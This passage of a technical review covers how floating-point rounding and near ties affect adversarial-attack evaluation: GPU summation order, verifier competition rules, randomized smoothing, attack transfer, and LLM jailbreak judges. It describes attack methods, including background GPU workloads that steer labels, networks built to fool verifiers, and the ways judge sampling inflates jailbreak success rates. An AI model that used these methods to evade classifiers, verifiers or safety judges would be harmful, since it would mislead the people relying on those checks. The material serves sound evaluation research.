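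Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, recorded the order of these updates while an Nvidia GH200 added a million numbers. Kendall's tau between runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.70 and was most often about 0.66, so roughly one pair of updates in six switched order between runs. Running a matrix multiplication alongside the sum left the range almost the same, but the values clustered around two levels instead of one. Dividing the GPU into virtual partitions also changed the distribution, while limiting its power had no notable effect. Cloud customers often cannot check these conditions because providers may not disclose them.

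### How far from a tie can a label flip?

The study's simplest classifier sorts inputs of 1,000 numbers into two classes. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the products, and chooses the class according to whether the total reaches zero. One weight is close to 1 and the other 999 are about −0.001. Shanmugavelu and colleagues chose inputs whose exact total is zero, then moved them away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹². The weight vector has a Euclidean length of 1, so each step also changes the exact total by 10⁻¹².

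| Orders tested | Spread of totals at the tie | Offset at which flips cease |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 identical runs on an H100 GPU | about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ (700 steps) |
| Simulated orders | about ±3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ (2,400 steps) |

The simulated orders produced a spread about three times as wide as the real runs did, so repeating a calculation a thousand times can miss orders that would change the label. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that a misclassification may appear only once in a thousand identical runs. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, and a 95 percent chance would take about 3,000 runs.

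The full range may be wider than even the simulated one. The researchers chose the weights to reduce the number of orders from 1,000 factorial to 1,000, which works if only the position of the large weight matters. But the other 999 products generally differ, so rearranging them could also change the rounding.

The absolute size of the spread is harder to interpret because the researchers do not give the width of the normal distribution from which they drew the inputs. They state that they used 64-bit arithmetic. If the inputs were around 1 in size, 64-bit rounding could shift the total by only about 10⁻¹³, so a spread of 3 × 10⁻⁹ suggests much larger inputs or coarser arithmetic. The researchers also report similar behavior in 16-bit and 32-bit formats, with a wider spread at lower precision.

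For models with more classes, the paper describes the gap as the difference between the most probable class and the second most probable. Its printed formula omits the subtraction and gives only the runner-up's score:

F(x) = max of f_i(x) over all classes i other than the predicted one

With two classes tied at 0.5, this formula gives 0.5, although the paper defines the boundary as the points where F is zero.

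### Can someone choose the order?

Someone sharing the GPU can influence the order of additions without changing the image. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran square matrix multiplications in a separate process and searched for the matrix size that most often pushed the classifier toward a chosen label. The search tried 100 sizes with 1,000 runs each, using earlier results to pick the next size. In the linear test, the best workload produced the desired label at least 82.7 percent of the time. It had no effect at 2,400 steps from the boundary, where the simulated orders had also stopped flipping the label.

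The paper's "learnable permutation" method searches directly for harmful orders of addition. It keeps the model and the input fixed and optimizes the order, much as PGD optimizes the pixels. It assumes that the hardware could produce any order. The result is an estimate that could be off in either direction, although the paper describes it as a worst-case bound. A gradient search can miss the worst order, and a GPU might never use the order that the search finds.

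### Results on graph networks

The larger experiments used graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network by combining information from their neighbors. Neighbors have no natural order, and a popular software library adds their contributions with atomic operations. The researchers trained 100 copies of a ten-layer model on CORA, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations, and tested them on 500 papers. They attacked the inputs with PGD, the fast gradient sign method, random noise, and an attack that finds examples near the boundary by minimizing the gap between classes.

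For each attack, the table shows the average number of correct classifications out of 500 at the strength where the chosen workload lowered that average the most.

| Attack and strength | Fixed order | Varying order, 10,000 runs | Chosen background workload | Learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Fast gradient sign, 0.1 | 340 | 340 | 328 | 321 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
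| Random noise, 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| Near-boundary attack, 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

These averages were the same for fixed orders and ordinary varying orders in all 21 settings tested, even though an input counted as misclassified if just one of the 10,000 runs gave a wrong label. The losses appeared only when the researchers chose the workload or the order. A workload counted as successful if it changed the label in at least 75 percent of 1,000 runs. The researchers call this threshold arbitrary, and the attack became ineffective when they raised it to 85 percent.

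The near-boundary attack was the only one for which the chosen workload lowered accuracy at all five strengths, which fits the idea that near ties are the vulnerable cases. But the paper does not report the gaps between classes, so it cannot show how small they had to be. It describes the workload as barely affecting the random attacks, yet at their highest strength the workload reduced the number of correct classifications by 13, as large a drop as it caused for PGD or the near-boundary attack at any strength.

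According to the abstract, standard evaluations may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6 percent. According to the text, this figure comes from combining the chosen workload with the near-boundary attack at a strength of 0.01. But in the paper's table, correct classifications in that setting fall from 316 to 303, a drop of 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1 percent of the original 316. Either way, the figure measures the effect of a deliberately chosen workload, not the error a normal evaluation would make on an undisturbed GPU.

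The figures show only the additional errors, so they also leave out attacks that narrowly succeed in one run and fail in another. The study counts an attacked input as wrong even if the model misclassifies it in 9,999 runs and classifies it correctly in one. Rounding can shift a small gap in either direction, so some of the successful attacks may have failed on a second run.

### When two verification tools disagree

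Near ties cause a different problem for verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a network has a stated property. For a classifier, the property is usually that no input within a distance budget ε changes the label. A verifier can prove this, find a counterexample (an adversarial example), or run out of time. If the counterexample has a tiny gap between classes, it may change the label on the machine that found it but not on the machine that checks it.

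The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, has had to set rules for these cases. It awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for an incorrect answer. When two tools disagree, the one claiming a counterexample has to supply it, and the organizers run that input through the network themselves, ignoring any outputs the tool reported.

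Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that replaying the same counterexample on different hardware could produce different outputs, so that it no longer violated the property. They had not noticed this problem in earlier years, and they responded by publishing two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly when replayed, while the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

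| Tool | Proofs credited, no tolerance | Proofs credited, with tolerance | Incorrect answers, no tolerance | Incorrect answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |

Each tool gained exactly as many incorrect answers as it lost proofs. Tolerance therefore turned 433 credited proofs into errors, 382 of them from SobolBox. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool did not change. NNV and another tool, nnenum, swapped fifth and sixth place.

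We can't tell from these figures how many of the 433 proofs were wrong. When a counterexample misses by less than 10⁻⁶, the property could be false, with rounding hiding the violation, or it could be barely true. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, lost no proofs, so it had not claimed to prove any of the disputed properties.

### The contradiction and the 2026 rule

With a tolerance, two verifiers can give opposite answers and both be correct. Suppose a linear model has a dual norm of 100 and its boundary lies 0.0000005 beyond the budget of 8/255. One verifier correctly proves that no image within 8/255 gets a different label. Another submits an image 0.0000008 beyond the budget, with a gap of 0.00003. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the distance, the organizers would accept this image as a counterexample and penalize the correct proof. The verifiers solved different problems, because the tolerance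 enlarged the set of permitted images.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new rule that treats inputs and outputs differently. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers then recompute the output with fixed versions of the software and check it against the original conditions.

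| Submitted input | Recomputed output | Points for the counterexample | Can it refute a rival's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification exactly | Meets it exactly | Full | Yes |
| Meets the specification exactly | Misses by at most 0.0001 | Full | No |
| Violates the specification | Any | None, treated as incorrect | No |

The image just outside the budget now fails the check. If the second verifier instead submits the best image at exactly 8/255, its gap is −0.00005, so it falls in the middle row. Both tools receive their points, and the organizers do not use the counterexample to declare the proof wrong. The report is slightly inconsistent about the scoring. It first says only counterexamples in the top row receive the regular score, then says those in the middle row receive full points.

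The 2026 tolerance on outputs is a hundred times as large as the 2025 tolerance, but it matters less because it cannot cause a rival's proof to be counted as an error. With this tolerance, an attack that narrowly fails still gets credit if its logit gap is at least −0.0001. As with any fixed threshold on the logit gap, its effect depends on the scale of the logits.

The published score tables do not show how often counterexamples fall into the middle class, because they put all accepted counterexamples in one column. α,β-CROWN, for instance, received credit for 1,182 counterexamples in the main track, with no breakdown by class. The tables also do not separate penalties for wrong proofs from penalties for counterexamples that were missing or failed the check. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect answers, 86 of them from a single benchmark of small two-class text networks, and nnenum had 58, 54 of them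 from the same benchmark.

Rounding can still decide some cases under the new rule. If the exact gap is −0.0000001 but the organizers' calculation rounds it to 0.0000001, the counterexample meets the strict test and counts as refuting a mathematically correct proof. If rounding works in the opposite direction, a genuine counterexample scores points but does not refute a false proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases depends on the software and hardware.

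Their reference environment also fixes the hardware less tightly than the software. The processor depends on the machine type each team chose, and in 2026 ten of the thirteen tools ran on one type and three on another. The check is repeatable for a given submission, but if two teams using different machine types submitted the same near tie, it could receive different verdicts. Kaulen and colleagues suggested research into counterexamples that remain valid across hardware platforms. One way to obtain them would be to require a positive gap larger than the possible rounding error.

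### When a proof fails on the deployed model

The same mismatch can make a robustness proof unreliable. Many verifiers are built for exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after every step. Suppose that, on the earlier machine with three significant digits, the original class's logit is the sum of 100, 0.4 and −100, and the wrong class's logit is 0.2. The exact sum is 0.4, so a verifier can correctly prove that the original class leads. But if the deployed model adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, gets a sum of 0, and assigns the wrong label.

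Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that this can happen with ordinary pretrained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, they found images that changed the label even though they were close to inputs a verifier had declared robust. The verifier's logic was complete, but it did not model floating-point rounding accurately.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) extend the argument. A verifier can account for its own rounding and correctly bound the exact output, but those bounds may not contain the output that a particular machine computes. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They designed these networks to fool verifiers, so the result proves that such failures are possible but doesn't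 show how common they are in ordinary models.

A verifier can account for rounding by requiring the original class to lead by more than rounding could change the gap. In the linear example, where rounding shifts the gap by at most about 0.02, the verifier could require a lead of more than 0.02 everywhere within the budget. With a dual norm of 100, this reduces the distance it can certify by only 0.0002, or 0.05/255. The calculation is much harder for a deep network, because each layer's rounding errors pass through all the later layers, and the bound has to cover every order of operations that the hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for deployed arithmetic take significantly more computation than guarantees for exact arithmetic.

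### Classifiers that are random by design

Some defenses deliberately make a classifier's output random, for instance by adding noise to the image or switching off random parts of the network. The same input can then get different labels even if every calculation is exact. If the model in the linear example itself added noise of 4/255 to every value, an input at the tie would fool it on only half of its runs. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack that finishes near the boundary works reliably.

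Randomness also disrupts attacks that see only the label. Such an attack can locate the boundary by binary search, testing the midpoint between an input with the original label and one with a wrong label. If noise produces a misleading answer, the search discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it. Repeating each query helps, but the number of repetitions needed grows quickly as the two labels become equally likely. If the wrong label appears 60 percent of the time, about 100 queries are enough to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence, but at 51 percent it takes about 10,000.

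PopSkipJump, an attack that Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause introduced in 2021, adapts an earlier label-only attack to classifiers whose labels vary between runs. It estimates the position of the boundary from many noisy labels and adjusts the number of queries to the amount of noise. The attack matched the quality of the original method at different noise levels, and its query count approached the original's as the noise decreased. The researchers found that the randomized defenses they tested offered almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks, because the noise made the search take more queries but didn't move the boundary much farther away. An input exactly on that boundary still succeeds on only half of its runs, so an attacker who wants a reliable result has to move the input past it.

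Randomized smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines the smoothed classifier's label as the class that the underlying model would choose most often under Gaussian noise. Nobody can compute this exactly for a deep network, so the paper's procedure counts the votes in a random sample of noisy copies. It then tests whether the top two classes could be equally likely, and abstains from giving a label if it cannot rule that out at a chosen error rate α.

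With α = 0.001, the lead that the winning class needs depends on the number of votes the top two classes receive between them:

| Votes for the top two classes | Share the leader needs |
|---|---|
| 100 | 67 percent |
| 1,000 | 55.3 percent |
| 10,000 | 51.7 percent |
| 100,000 | 50.5 percent |

A vote of 60 to 40 leads to an abstention, while 600 to 400 produces a label. The threshold resembles a required gap κ, but it comes from the sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. More votes can settle a close contest, but the procedure will nearly always abstain on an exact tie, however many votes it takes. The chance that it returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true choice is at most α.

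The lead in the vote also determines the guarantee. If the most likely class has a probability of at least p under noise with standard deviation σ, and p is above one half, no change with an L2 length below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The guaranteed distance is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.25σ at p = 0.6 and 2.33σ at p = 0.99. In practice, the procedure uses a cautious lower estimate of p from the sample, so a narrow lead yields a short guarantee or none.

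Abstentions make attacks harder to score. An attack that turns a lopsided vote into an even one removes the correct label without producing a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues count an abstention against the model, because a test image adds to certified accuracy only if the procedure returns the correct class without abstaining. But an attack success rate that requires a wrong label would count the same abstention as a failed attack.

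Rounding can also invalidate smoothing's guarantee, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed an example in which the standard procedure certifies that there is no adversarial example within a distance of 1.26, although one exists at a distance of 0.8. Their modified version for images with whole-number pixel values remains valid under rounding, runs at nearly the same speed, and gave very similar certificates on the image classifiers they tested.

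## Do wide-gap attacks carry over to other models?

An attacker who cannot see inside the model they want to fool (the victim) can build an adversarial input on their own model (the source, or surrogate) and then try it on the victim. The input transfers if it fools both models. The scores two models give the same image usually differ by much more than rounding changes one model's scores. An input can therefore fool the source on every replay and still have too small a gap to fool the victim.

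### Two models, two boundaries

With the linear example as the source, the gap starts at −2 and rises by 100 for each unit of L∞ distance. A victim model might also be linear, start at −2 and have weights of the same size, but with a quarter of them opposite in sign. An attack that follows the source's signs would then raise the victim's gap through three quarters of the inputs and lower it through the rest, so the victim's gap would rise half as fast.

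| L∞ distance | Source gap | Victim gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1/255 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 8/255 | 1.14 | −0.43 |
| 10.2/255 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 4.27 | 1.14 |

A minimum-distance attack stops halfway to the victim's boundary. If r is the rise in the victim's gap for each unit of rise in the source's gap, the attack reaches the victim's boundary at

κ = |victim's starting gap| / r − |source's starting gap|

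Here r is 0.5 and κ is 2. If 40 percent of the signs differed, r would be 0.2, and the attack would need a κ of 8 and a distance of 25.5/255. If half differed, r would be 0 and no κ would be large enough. If more than half differed, widening the source's gap would push the victim further toward the original class.

A wide gap can also fail where a narrower one transfers. If the attack changes only the inputs whose weights have the same sign in both models, with a limit of 8/255, the gap is 0.35 in each model and the image fools both. Changing every input under the same limit widens the source model's gap to 1.14, but the victim model still predicts the original label. The successful perturbation is also 13 percent smaller in L2 distance. An attacker does not know which weights match in sign, but attacking several source models at once favors changes that work on all of them.

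### κ as a transfer setting

Carlini and Wagner trained two models, each on half of the MNIST training images, and built adversarial examples on one of them with κ between 0 and 40. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached 20, then stayed near 100 percent. Against a defensively distilled network, the rate reached 100 percent only at κ = 40. Float32 probabilities are saturated at both κ = 20 and κ = 40, so the probability gap could not be used to distinguish them. They plotted the transfer rate against κ alone, although a larger κ also moves the image farther from the original.

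In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test with their elastic-net attack, which adds an L1-distance penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective. The penalty is on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so it favors large changes to a few pixels. Against a distilled MNIST network, the elastic-net attack transferred nearly 99 percent of the time at κ = 50. Carlini and Wagner's attack peaked at nearly 88 percent at κ = 40, short of the 100 percent in the original test. They also ran an iterative gradient attack, using the smallest budget that fooled the source network for each image. These narrow successes transferred less than 2 percent of the time.

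Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, later tested the same attacks on a stronger model, the MNIST model that Mądry's group had hardened by training it on PGD examples. They used 1,000 test images with random target classes, and either one or three undefended source models with the same architecture. Each cell below gives the targeted transfer rate and the mean L2 distance of the successful examples.

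| κ | Carlini–Wagner, one source | Carlini–Wagner, three sources | Elastic-net, one source | Elastic-net, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 percent, 1.11 | 1.1 percent, 2.48 | 3.6 percent, 2.22 | 27.4 percent, 3.21 |
| 30 | 4.8 percent, 3.24 | 69.4 percent, 4.86 | 32.7 percent, 3.74 | 85.8 percent, 5.18 |
| 50 | 51.5 percent, 5.46 | 92.9 percent, 8.04 | 67.2 percent, 5.40 | 98.5 percent, 7.71 |
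| 70 | 75.8 percent, 7.50 | 34.8 percent, 10.88 | 82.7 percent, 7.23 | 67.2 percent, 10.36 |

Up to κ = 50, both the transfer rate and the distance rise with κ in every column. The hardened model's training covered changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Of these 16 settings, only Carlini and Wagner's attack on one source at κ = 10 has a mean L∞ distance below that limit, and it transferred 0.1 percent of the time. The high rates therefore do not show that the model fails within the limit. Sharma and Chen argue instead that L∞ is a poor measure of visible change, since the elastic-net images look less distorted than PGD images with a similar L∞ distance.

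κ alone does not determine how well an attack transfers. With three source models and κ = 10, the elastic-net attack succeeded about 25 times as often as Carlini and Wagner's, at a somewhat larger L2 distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack also transferred better from three source models at κ = 30 than from one at κ = 50, despite the narrower gap and smaller L1, L2 and L∞ distances. However, a gap on three combined models is not quite the same quantity as a gap on one.

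Distance alone does not determine transfer either. Targeted PGD built on three source models peaked at a transfer rate of 68.5 percent, with an L∞ budget of 0.6 and a mean L2 distance of 8.95. The elastic-net attack reached 85.8 percent at a smaller L2 distance of 5.18. Untargeted PGD reached 99.9 percent at a budget of 0.8, but that result is little evidence of transfer, because a budget of 0.5 can already turn every image into the same uniform gray.

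The optimizer, rather than the wider gap itself, may explain the drop at κ = 70. With three sources, the transfer rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 92.9 to 34.8 percent even though the distance grew. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar drop at large κ and attributed it to the optimizer, which may fail to find an example with such a wide gap on the source, leaving nothing to transfer. The single-source results fit this explanation, since the rate kept rising there and a gap of 70 should be easier to reach on one model than on three. To find out whether the optimizer caused the drop, an evaluator would have to count only the images that reached κ on the source.

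Raising κ made less difference on ImageNet. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a 2018 comparison of 18 models, found that this only slightly improved the transfer of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The attack still transferred less well than both the elastic-net attack and an iterative gradient attack.

### Why cross-entropy stops widening the gap

Targeted attacks are harder to transfer than untargeted ones. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, traced part of the difficulty to the loss function. They used targeted cross-entropy to attack 50 images on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and tracked the gap between the target class's logit and those of the 20 highest-scoring other classes. The gap grew quickly in the first few iterations and then leveled off, after which the logits fell together.

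The last layer computes each class's logit from a list of features, using a weight vector W_i for class i. With respect to those features, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy is

sum over i ≠ t of p_i · (W_i − W_t)

where t is the target. Once the target's probability is close to 1, this gradient nearly vanishes, which Weng and colleagues give as the reason the gap stops growing. It is probably not the whole reason, because their attack, like PGD, follows only the gradient's signs.

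The direction of the gradient matters too. If two rival classes have logits 10 and 12 below the target's, cross-entropy puts 88 percent of its push against them on the nearer one. Dividing all the logits by 5 reduces that share to 60 percent, so the attack lowers the two rivals more evenly. Without this scaling, an attack may keep lowering the nearest rival only for another to take its place.

Weng and colleagues tested three corrections:

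- The temperature version applies a constant temperature T.
- The margin version rescales the logits in the same way as Yu and colleagues' method with t = 1, which keeps the target's probability below 0.73.
- The angle version drops cross-entropy and minimizes the angle between the image's features and the target's weight vector.

They compared these with a simpler loss from earlier work that maximizes the target's logit. At a very high temperature the two approaches coincide, because every p_i approaches 1/K and the gradient approaches (average weight vector − W_t)/T. The average is close to zero, which leaves −W_t/T, the same direction as the gradient of the simpler loss.

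All the attacks had a budget of 16/255 and ran for 300 iterations on 1,000 images. The table gives targeted transfer rates in percent.

| Source and victim | Cross-entropy | Target's logit | T = 5 | Margin | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 42.7 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 29.1 | 62.4 | 66.1 | 65.7 | 65.2 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 4.6 | 10.9 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
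| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 18.4 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.3 | 13.9 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The temperature correction raised transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 by 35 points without a larger L∞ budget. This is better evidence that a wider gap improves transfer than the MNIST tests gave, because in those tests the distance grew along with κ. It still does not isolate the gap's effect, because the corrections also change the perturbation's direction and may change its L2 distance.

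Other results in the same study are harder to explain by the gap. With cross-entropy, transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 rose from 27.0 percent after 20 iterations to 42.7 percent after 300, even though the gap had leveled off early. Raising T further, from 5 to 20, increased the target's logit but lowered transfer from 77.8 to 74.3 percent. With Inception-v3 as the source model, no correction brought transfer above 3.3 percent. The published curves of the gap come from ResNet-50, so it is unclear whether the gap stayed narrow on Inception-v3 or widened without improving transfer.

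The choice of target can matter as much as the loss. When the target was the class the model already ranked second, attacks using plain cross-entropy transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 in 81.2 percent of cases, and setting T = 5 raised this to 92.0 percent.

Three members of the group later concluded that the gap was not enough by itself. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, point out that the best correction differs from one source model to another, and that models also differ in how widely their logits spread. Their new correction divides the logits by

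(highest logit − mean logit) / (standard deviation × T)

Weng, Luo and Li also tried dividing the logits by the standard deviation and T alone, which beat the target-logit loss but did worse than the earlier temperature and margin corrections. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, which transfer relatively well to each other, have similar logit spreads. Weng, Luo and Li suggest that models with similar spreads share more of their decision boundaries, but this is a conjecture based on a few models.

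### Separating the gap from the distance

Researchers long believed that the better an attack fools its source model, the worse it transfers to other models. They usually cited the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that fools the source less often than its iterative version but transfers better. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the source. The iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6 percent of images and VGG-16 on 36.5 percent. The single-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2 percent and VGG-16 on 54.6 percent.

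Part of the difference comes from how far each attack moves the image. The iterative attack took ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel value changed by the full L∞ budget only if all ten steps moved it the same way. The single step changed nearly every value by the full budget. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, varied the size and number of steps and found that transfer rose with the L2 size of the perturbation. With enough iterations, the iterative attack overtook the single-step one. L2 size cannot explain this, because the single-step perturbation is already about as large as the L∞ budget allows.

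They also recorded the original class's rank among the 1,000 classes after the attack, which is more informative than whether the label changed but less informative than the gap. When the original class ranked lower on the source model, it also tended to rank lower on the victim model. This supports a link between attack strength and transfer, but the settings that lowered the original class's rank also enlarged the perturbation.

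Attacks with the same success rate on the source model can transfer very differently. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a plain iterative attack and a version that adjusts its gradients using nearby points both fooled the source, ResNet-50, on 99.6 percent of images. The adjusted version fooled VGG-16 on 70.8 percent, almost twice the plain version's rate. It fooled ViT, which has a quite different architecture, on 31.9 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the plain version. The benchmark records only whether images were misclassified, so it does not show whether the adjusted version also produced wider gaps on the source.

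Transfer also depends on the source model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a well-chosen source can produce high transfer rates under a permissive protocol, which overstate how well an attack transfers in general. A source's own robustness does not reliably predict which source will work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and found that, across nine attacks, the correlation with transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper treats these values as no correlation, although a coefficient near 0.5 would be moderate.

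An attack that succeeds more often on the source model may not transfer better to other models. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start an attack with cross-entropy and then switch to the difference-of-logits ratio. On one CIFAR-10 model, this lowered robust accuracy to 67.67 percent, compared with 70.28 percent for cross-entropy alone and 68.23 percent for the ratio alone. They tested each attack only on the model it was built for. The extra images that the combined attack flips may be narrow successes, which the two-boundary example suggests are the least likely to transfer.

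*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) approaches transfer through a different gap, the target's lead in probability under an ideal classifier. The paper assumes that real models differ from this classifier by a limited amount on average. If the ideal gap is γ, and a victim's gap differs from it by at most B on average, Markov's inequality gives

probability of transfer ≥ 1 − B/γ

With B = 0.1, an ideal gap of 0.5 guarantees transfer to at least 80 percent of victims, while an ideal gap of 0.1 guarantees nothing. The formula does not include the source model's gap, so an attack that widens that gap by exploiting the source model's peculiarities does not raise the bound.

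## Does the problem arise when a judge scores attacks on language models?

An image classifier's label shows directly whether an attack worked. A language model produces text, so an evaluator has to decide which texts count as successes. In safety tests, an attack (often called a jailbreak) is a prompt designed to get an answer the model should refuse to give. A judge, often a second language model, usually decides whether the attack worked by reading the request and the answer and labeling the answer harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge labels an answer harmful.

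Near ties can occur in both the attacked model and the judge. The attacked model may give two possible next tokens (words or word fragments) almost equal scores, so that a tiny numerical change leads to a different continuation. The judge may be close to a tie on a borderline answer and label it harmful on one run and harmless on the next.

### Near ties between tokens

A language model picks a token at every step of its answer, so ties have more chances to occur than in a classifier, which picks one label per input. If exact ties occurred independently at each token, at the 1.5 percent rate that Khan and R measured, a 100-token answer would have a 78 percent chance of containing at least one.

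*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to the same question under greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, a logit gap of about 0.125. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. The change in the gap is about one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32. Across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, one model's accuracy on a set of competition math problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in float32.

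In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on 100 school math problems in two 16-bit formats. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied where the outputs split. In matched outputs that stayed the same, the median gap between the top two logits was about 5.9.

People who use a hosted model can't control all of this. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a server groups requests into batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of additions. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that when Thinking Machines sent 1,000 identical requests to a large model, it got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

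Two different texts can still get the same verdict. On a set of programming tasks, Du and colleagues found that only 26.2 percent of one model's outputs matched token for token across the two formats, but 97.6 percent gave the same result when they ran the code.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching changes refusals. On three small models, 0.51 percent of the automated safety labels changed. Kadadekar read 63 candidate cases and found only 17 real changes in behavior. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent, though only one person reviewed the cases. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed score, 22 changed label again with standard software and none did with software designed to give the same result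 at any batch size.

The changes did not consistently favor the attacker. In a larger test on 15 models, 159 answers went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. These rates come from general test prompts, so they may understate the problem for prompts that an attacker has adjusted until they barely work.

### The formula for repeated verdicts

Suppose a judge labels a particular answer harmful with probability q. The answer passes one check with probability q and passes k independent checks with probability

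q^k

An evaluator could instead require only one harmful verdict out of k, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The two rules treat borderline answers in opposite ways:

| q | Passes one check | Passes all ten | Passes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 percent | almost never | 40 percent |
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 0.95 | 95 percent | 60 percent | almost always |

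For a judge that chooses between two labels, q depends on the judge's own logit gap. If "harmful" leads by g and the judge samples its verdict at temperature θ, then

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/θ))

At a temperature of 1, an exact tie gives q = 0.5 and a gap of 2.94 gives q = 0.95. Halving the temperature raises the 0.95 to 0.997, which raises the chance of passing all ten checks from 60 to 97 percent, although the answer and the gap stay the same. At temperature 0, the judge always picks the leading label, so its verdict depends only on the sign of the gap, and repeating the check ten times gives no more information about whether the gap is small than checking once.

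The success rate over a whole test set is the average of q^k across the answers. An attack with a success rate of 80 percent on a single check might have q = 1 on four fifths of its answers and q = 0 on the rest. Requiring ten harmful verdicts then leaves the rate at 80 percent. If every answer has q = 0.8, the same requirement lowers the rate to 11 percent. The size of the fall indicates how much of the original rate came from borderline answers.

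### Ten verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this drop for four attacks on five models, using two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. A stricter rule cannot raise the rate, so only the size of the drop is informative. One attack fell from 96 to 80 percent. If q had been 0.96 for every answer, the rate would have fallen to 66 percent, so the disagreement was concentrated in a minority of answers.

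The fall of 12 to 24 points disappeared when the judge ran at temperature 0. The paper describes the repeated checks in some places as new attempts with the same prompt and in others as new verdicts on the same answer. But the attacked model sampled its answers at random, so the results of new attempts would probably have varied even with a deterministic judge. The unchanged rates suggest that the judge scored one saved answer ten times, and that the fall reflects the judge's inconsistency rather than the attack's.

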